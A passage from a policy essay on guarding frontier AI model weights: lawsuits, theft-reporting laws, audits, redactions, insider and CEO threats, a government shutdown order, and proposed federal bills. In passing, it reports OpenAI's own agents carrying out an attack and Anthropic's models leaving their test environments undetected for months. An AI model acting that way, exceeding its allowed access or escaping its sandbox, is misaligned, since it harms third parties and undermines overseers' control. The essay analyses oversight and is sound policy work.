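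Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares, and does not claim negligence. Florida had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June for negligence and strict liability as well as nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

The penalties California seeks under the Unfair Competition Law could be small. The maximum is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so if a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the most it could impose would be $400,000. The court might count violations differently, and California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged conduct.

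California's more important request is for an order requiring OpenAI to end the nuisance. Before any theft occurs, an attorney general could seek a similar order against a developer that guards dangerous weights badly. The state would not have to trace an attack, and the developer would still have money to spend on security. If California wins, that approach will look more promising. The case will not settle whether a developer is liable for harm a thief causes with stolen weights, because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack.

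### Proposals to change the rules

Eastland reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks consider existing liability law more effective than new rules. But Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland it was unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm. The hospital case would depend on that question.

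In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

That description fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it fits the hospital case poorly because the gang intended that attack, although the developer did not, and the developer could argue that the gang's altered copy was no longer its model. If Congress wants the clause to cover theft, it should name stolen weights. State law could still help the families in the meantime, since Jacobs called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy,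 Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, press release, 2026).

Under the *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June, a developer that met a federal security standard could still be sued. Anthropic proposes that complying with federal rules should not by itself give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law, and that federal rules should leave state common-law claims such as negligence in place. This position is notable for a likely defendant, because companies often ask for such protection in return for accepting regulation. The proposal would preserve the families' existing claims without making them any easier to win.

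A jury might still treat compliance with a demanding federal standard as evidence that a developer was careful. Violating the standard could establish negligence almost automatically, as violating the local rule did in *Ross v. Hartman*. Because compliance would not give immunity, a developer that knew the standard was too weak for its newest model would have a reason to exceed it.

The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for a replacement after the year's incidents with AI agents. A revised Product Liability Directive covers software sold after December 9, 2026, but exempts manufacturers from liability for products they did not put on the market. A developer could use that exemption if thieves stole its model before release.

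## What the owner owes the public

Liability compensates victims after stolen weights have hurt them. If an owner guards dangerous weights on other people's behalf, it also owes those people protection before anyone is hurt, including a warning when a thief gets in and some way to check its security. The same reasoning limits what the company's own managers may do with the model. A government would most likely have to enforce these duties and limits, and governments can abuse that power too.

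### Must an owner report a theft?

On the property view, a theft of model weights is the owner's private matter. Announcing it could frighten investors and customers and invite lawsuits, so the owner may reasonably keep quiet. On the hazard view, silence delays other people who need to respond. With prompt warning, hospitals could repair their systems sooner, and the police might find the thief's copy before it spreads.

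The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report every "critical safety incident", but theft of a frontier model's weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text of the state's own reporting law, the RAISE Act, uses the same definition. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies can follow the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with its AI Act, though they may comply in other ways. Those that sign the code agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration (unauthorised copying out) of weights.

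| | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does it cover a theft that has hurt nobody yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Theft of weights that results in death or injury | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that it happened | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
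| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | Five days after the developer learns its model was involved | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Probably |

Suppose the San Francisco developer in the hospital example discovers the theft the day after it happens. Under SB 53, it has no duty to report the theft during the four months the gang spends preparing its attack. The duty begins only after patients have been hurt, and the developer may not know by then that the gang used its model. The European code would require it to report within the first week.

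Both states have a faster rule for emergencies, but it has the same gap. A developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft doesn't count as a critical safety incident until somebody has been hurt, so the rule doesn't cover a first attack, even if the developer can foresee it.

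A theft might still be reportable as harm from a "catastrophic risk", which includes property damage of more than $1 billion. Cyberattacks count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a gang directed a stolen model step by step while it emptied bank accounts, the developer could argue that it did not have to report even a $2 billion loss.

The European position is less certain than the table suggests. The AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, so a developer could argue that a theft that causes no harm doesn't qualify. But the code lists exfiltration separately from deaths, injuries and damage to infrastructure, each with its own deadline. That entry would have little purpose if it applied only after one of the other harms had occurred, so a theft probably qualifies even without them.

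The best reason for requiring an injury is to spare officials many trivial reports. That reason suits ordinary hacking attempts but hardly applies to thefts of frontier weights, since none has been publicly confirmed so far. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for federal law has no injury condition. Developers would have to report any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights within 15 days of discovering it or having good reason to believe it happened. This duty is broader than either state's, and Anthropic would itself have to comply with it. New York may be able to match it without a new law because, according to Wiley, the new office can add reporting requirements by rule.

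Both state laws would also miss the university's biology model from the earlier example. They cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A common estimate of training computation is

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Assuming a trillion training tokens, the seven-billion-weight biology model took about 4 × 10²² operations to train, less than a two-thousandth of the threshold. New York's law also exempts the state's universities when they do academic research. A computation threshold is easy to apply and spares small companies, but on the hazard view the duty to report should depend on what a thief could do with the weights.

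### Who hears the warning

A report to a state office doesn't by itself warn a hospital. California and New York both exempt these reports from their public records laws. Officials may share a report with other parts of government but don't have to. The public will get anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

Some secrecy is sensible, because a public announcement could alert a thief whom the police are about to arrest, or tell other criminals that there is a copy to buy. But officials can warn the people at risk without naming the developer. They need only tell hospitals and software companies that criminals probably have a model that can exploit a certain kind of flaw, and which repairs to do first. A good rule would require the developer to report the theft confidentially within days, and the government to then send such warnings.

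The penalties are too small to make a reluctant company report a theft. In New York, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Investors recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. If news of a theft cut that value by 1%, the loss would be more than 9,000 times the maximum first fine. Under Anthropic's proposal, penalties would grow with repeated violations and worldwide revenue, which would deter large companies better.

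A company also can't report a theft it hasn't noticed. Representative Greg Casar (2026) pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the first break-in by its models during tests, in April, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. No weights were stolen in these incidents, but they show that requiring companies to report thefts does little unless they must also check for them.

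If managers know about a theft and hide it, an employee may be the only person who can report it. SB 53 protects certain employees who tell the state attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who finds that criminals have a dangerous model would have a good claim to that protection, even though the company might not yet have to report anything.

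### Letting inspectors in

Outsiders can't judge from a company's public statements how well it guards its weights. After the test incidents, Anthropic told Congress that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented them. Casar replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while Anthropic withheld the logs. He also complained that Anthropic had not said how often its models had left their test environments in the past year, or whether it had told anyone. The assessment Anthropic published in September answered some of his other questions, but the company still chose what to release.

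Trade secrecy is a weak reason to keep inspectors out altogether. Information usually remains a trade secret if the owner shares it only with people who must keep it confidential, and companies already share their financial records with auditors on those terms. The more serious objection is that each additional inspector is another person who could leak the information.

That risk is usually small compared with the benefit. In the earlier example of 300 employees with access to the weights, the yearly risk of theft by an insider was about 3%. Ten inspectors with the same access would add about 0.1 percentage points. If their advice cut the company's overall risk of theft from 4.5% to 4%, the benefit would be five times the added risk. Most inspectors also don't need access to the weights, because they can read access logs, interview staff, check the list of authorised copies and try to break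 in without it.

The greater danger is that inspectors learn where the security weaknesses are. An auditing firm that visited all five frontier companies would have notes on how to steal from each of them, and an intelligence service might find the firm easier to break into than the companies. Anthropic's proposal would therefore require evaluators with sensitive access to protect it in proportion to the harm a breach could cause, and to promise not to copy or keep confidential information.

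*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how such inspections could work. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its information security and unreleased models, and check both what it claims and what it does. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. In some cases an AI system could analyse the material and give the auditors only a summary. The board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report, and the public would get a shortened one.

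One proposal for auditing AI companies defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second gives auditors more access, so they need to trust the company less, and the proposal recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet. For now, auditors can find careless security much more reliably than they can expose a company determined to hide a theft.

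Some of the authors work for organisations that test AI models, which would get more business if audits became standard. They do address the risk that auditors will go easy on the companies that pay them, recommending rules against shopping around for a friendly auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and an urgent search for other ways to pay for audits. They also want findings to expire when the facts change, which matters for weights because a single new data centre can create a weakness that last month's audit could not have found.

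### Two reasons to black out a page

Anthropic's current policy lists intellectual property and public safety as separate reasons for removing material from the public version of a risk report, along with legal obligations and personal privacy. SB 53 likewise allows companies to remove trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety, but requires them to describe and justify what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

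A company often has both commercial and security reasons to keep the same fact secret. The number of weights in a model, for example, would interest a competitor and would also tell a thief how much data to smuggle out. But the two reasons justify hiding it from different people. A company protecting a trade secret mainly needs to keep it from competitors, so it can show the secret to a regulator or an auditor who has promised confidentiality. A detail that would help a thief break in should go to as few people as possible, even if it has little commercial value.

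A reader can't judge a redaction without knowing why the company made it. Since July, Anthropic has promised to disclose every redaction and to try to justify each one briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be very general. Labeling each redaction "commercial" or "safety" would be more useful. If a company then labeled embarrassing test results "safety", it would be making a specific claim that an outside reviewer could reject.

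Anthropic has a procedure for outside review. Reviewers see an almost complete report and publish their view of its reasoning and of whether the redactions fairly balance the company's interests against the public's. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. But Anthropic must have a review only if the trust asks for one, or if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that meets the threshold for automated AI research.

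The procedure has one exception that fits the property view better than the hazard view. Anthropic may withhold information from reviewers if sharing it would endanger the company's legal right to treat it as confidential, but not just to reduce the risk of a leak. If the aim were only to protect the public, the risk of a leak would be the better reason to withhold information. Anthropic expects to use the exception rarely, and it should rarely need to, since reviewers must keep the information confidential anyway.

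Anthropic has also narrowed internal access to its full risk reports. Before July, all staff with ordinary clearance were to receive them. The policy now guarantees them to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is a good security reason, but the change leaves fewer people who could notice if the public version were misleading.

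### When the owner is the threat

Suppose an AI company's chief executive orders an engineer to run a model without refusal training or monitoring and use it to break into a rival's computers. On the property view, nobody has stolen the weights, because they belong to the company and the chief executive runs it, though shareholders might object if they found out. On the hazard view, it makes little difference to the victims whether a thief or the chief executive was behind the attack.

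Anthropic's policy recommends that, once a model can automate AI research, developers be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require written rules on internal use, along with controls or monitoring to stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around them. The recommendation also covers the most privileged engineers and takes into account that a company's internal tools often have fewer restrictions than its products.

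Ordinary security doesn't constrain a company's leaders, because it gives administrators control over everyone else, and the administrators work for the chief executive. To constrain its leaders, a company could require two approvals to run an unguarded model, one of them from somebody the chief executive can't dismiss. It could send a copy of the access logs to the board or an outside auditor, so that nobody in management could delete them. It could also split the key that decrypts the weights between the company and an independent body.

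Each of these measures has drawbacks. An outside keyholder could block urgent work or become a target for spies. A determined chief executive could replace the staff who object, but this would take time, and the replacements would know why their predecessors had left. These controls are therefore better at slowing and exposing abuse than at preventing it.

This is one of the recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. The company's rules still depend a good deal on the chief executive, who approves each risk report together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Staff can report violations anonymously, and at least one board member must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, though one would be easy to add.

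### The order that took Fable 5 offline

A government can supervise the owner, but the US government did so badly in June 2026. After the Fable 5 jailbreak, it ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, and officials had described the evidence only verbally.

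The Commerce Department issued the order, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The department did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The act lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular customers in China, but never on anything like this scale. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

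The government gave no public reasons for the June order, so nobody could tell whether it was being cautious or retaliating against Anthropic. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Kahn reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former official in the same administration, said he couldn't tell whether it was. Others blamed Anthropic. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

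As Girnus points out, a company that argues its model is too dangerous for strangers to hold has also given the government an argument for taking control. The company may still be right about the danger, but this is a reason to settle the limits of government power before an emergency.

The order also did nothing to protect the weights, which stayed on the company's servers. It restricted who could use the service, cutting off defenders along with everyone else. About two weeks later, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, shortly before it lifted the controls altogether. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic then promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Early testing is a good idea, but Anthropic made this promise when it was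 about to sell shares to the public and the government had just switched off its best products. Other developers did not have to make the same promise.

In its statement, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". To that end, its June proposal would let a federal agency act only on listed grounds, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. In an emergency, the agency could impose a temporary restriction that would lapse unless a court upheld it. This last provision is the most valuable, because a government sometimes has to act before it can prove its case.

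To cover theft, the proposal would need to add weak security to its grounds for blocking a model. A ban on releasing a model doesn't stop anyone from stealing it, so the agency would also need the power to order a company to move badly guarded weights offline, strengthen their protection or, in the worst case, delete them.

### The bills before Congress

Three proposals in Congress would give the government lasting powers of this kind, though none had become law by early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. They differ in how early and how closely it could intervene:

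- **FRONTIER Act:** The revised version has no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act:** A developer would need approval before it released an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act:** Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of this would not begin for 18 months.

Evaluators inside the company are the most promising of these ideas for protecting weights. Approval before release may come too late, because a thief can take the weights as soon as training ends, and it may never apply to a company's most dangerous model if that model is used only internally. A resident evaluator could notice within days that a company had left a copy on a poorly guarded server. Evaluators would also be insiders, so they would need the same vetting and monitoring as the staff. The 18-month delay is a serious weakness,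 since open-weight models can match a frontier model in well under a year.

All three bills rely on the department that issued the June order, so requiring it to publish its reasons and giving companies quick access to a court matter more than the exact list of its powers. A regulator that must explain why it blocked one company's model and not another's will find it harder to punish a political opponent.

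### Should the state guard the weights?

Some people want the government to go further and treat the most dangerous models as military secrets. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) compares frontier AI companies to private nuclear facilities and bioweapons laboratories, and proposes three tiers of models. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would have to publish safety evaluations, and the state would enforce the secrecy of the models' weights. For the riskiest models, the government would audit the data centres, vet and clear the staff, and classify both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

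Arnold is a political scientist who has written books about excessive government secrecy, so he doesn't propose this lightly. He argues mainly that a commercial company can't be expected to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service. Companies have largely conceded this by excluding the most capable state attackers from their security standards. A government can warn companies about spies, pay for protection that isn't profitable, and investigate job applicants more thoroughly than a private employer can.

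Arnold also worries that China could use stolen models to gain military and economic superiority, and he wants the United States to keep its lead. This part of his case is about national advantage, not public safety, and is closer to the property view, with the nation as the owner. A government that reasons this way might guard weights well against foreigners but use them itself in ways that endanger other people, including its own citizens.

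The strongest objection to military secrecy is that it hides failures as well as weights. If a model's test results and security incidents are state secrets, outside researchers can't check them, and an employee who reveals a cover-up may go to prison. Officials can describe anything embarrassing as too dangerous to publish. A company can do the same on a smaller scale, and it may favor a system that lets only a few cleared firms compete.

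Secrecy of this kind would also concentrate power. Whoever controls the only copies of a much stronger model could use it for surveillance, hacking or propaganda, and few people would be able to notice. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms in February because it was a private company that controlled its own models. Refusing hurt the company, but under full state custody it might have had no say. Leaving all control with the company isn't good either, since its chief executive is no more accountable to the public than a general is.

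Dividing control of the weights is better than publishing them, which would end the monopoly but also arm criminals, as the dispute over open weights showed. The company can hold the weights, while government inspectors check its security and independent evaluators publish their findings. Courts can review any order to block a model, and no one in the company or the government should be able to run an unguarded copy alone. Any of these parties might fail, but an abuse would usually require several of them to cooperate or at least stay silent.

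Secrecy can also cover much less than Arnold's top tier does. The public's safety depends on keeping attackers from getting the weights, the code needed to run them and the details of how they are protected. It rarely requires hiding what a model can broadly do, which security level the company has reached, how many thefts it has suffered or what rules its executives must follow. Vetting, guarded buildings and government help against spies don't require classifying those facts.

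The secrecy should also have an end date, because the public-safety reason for guarding a model's weights disappears once anyone can download an equally dangerous model. A law could make each secrecy order expire after, say, six months unless the government showed an independent court that the weights would still give an attacker something new. To keep the model secret after that, officials would have to acknowledge a different reason.
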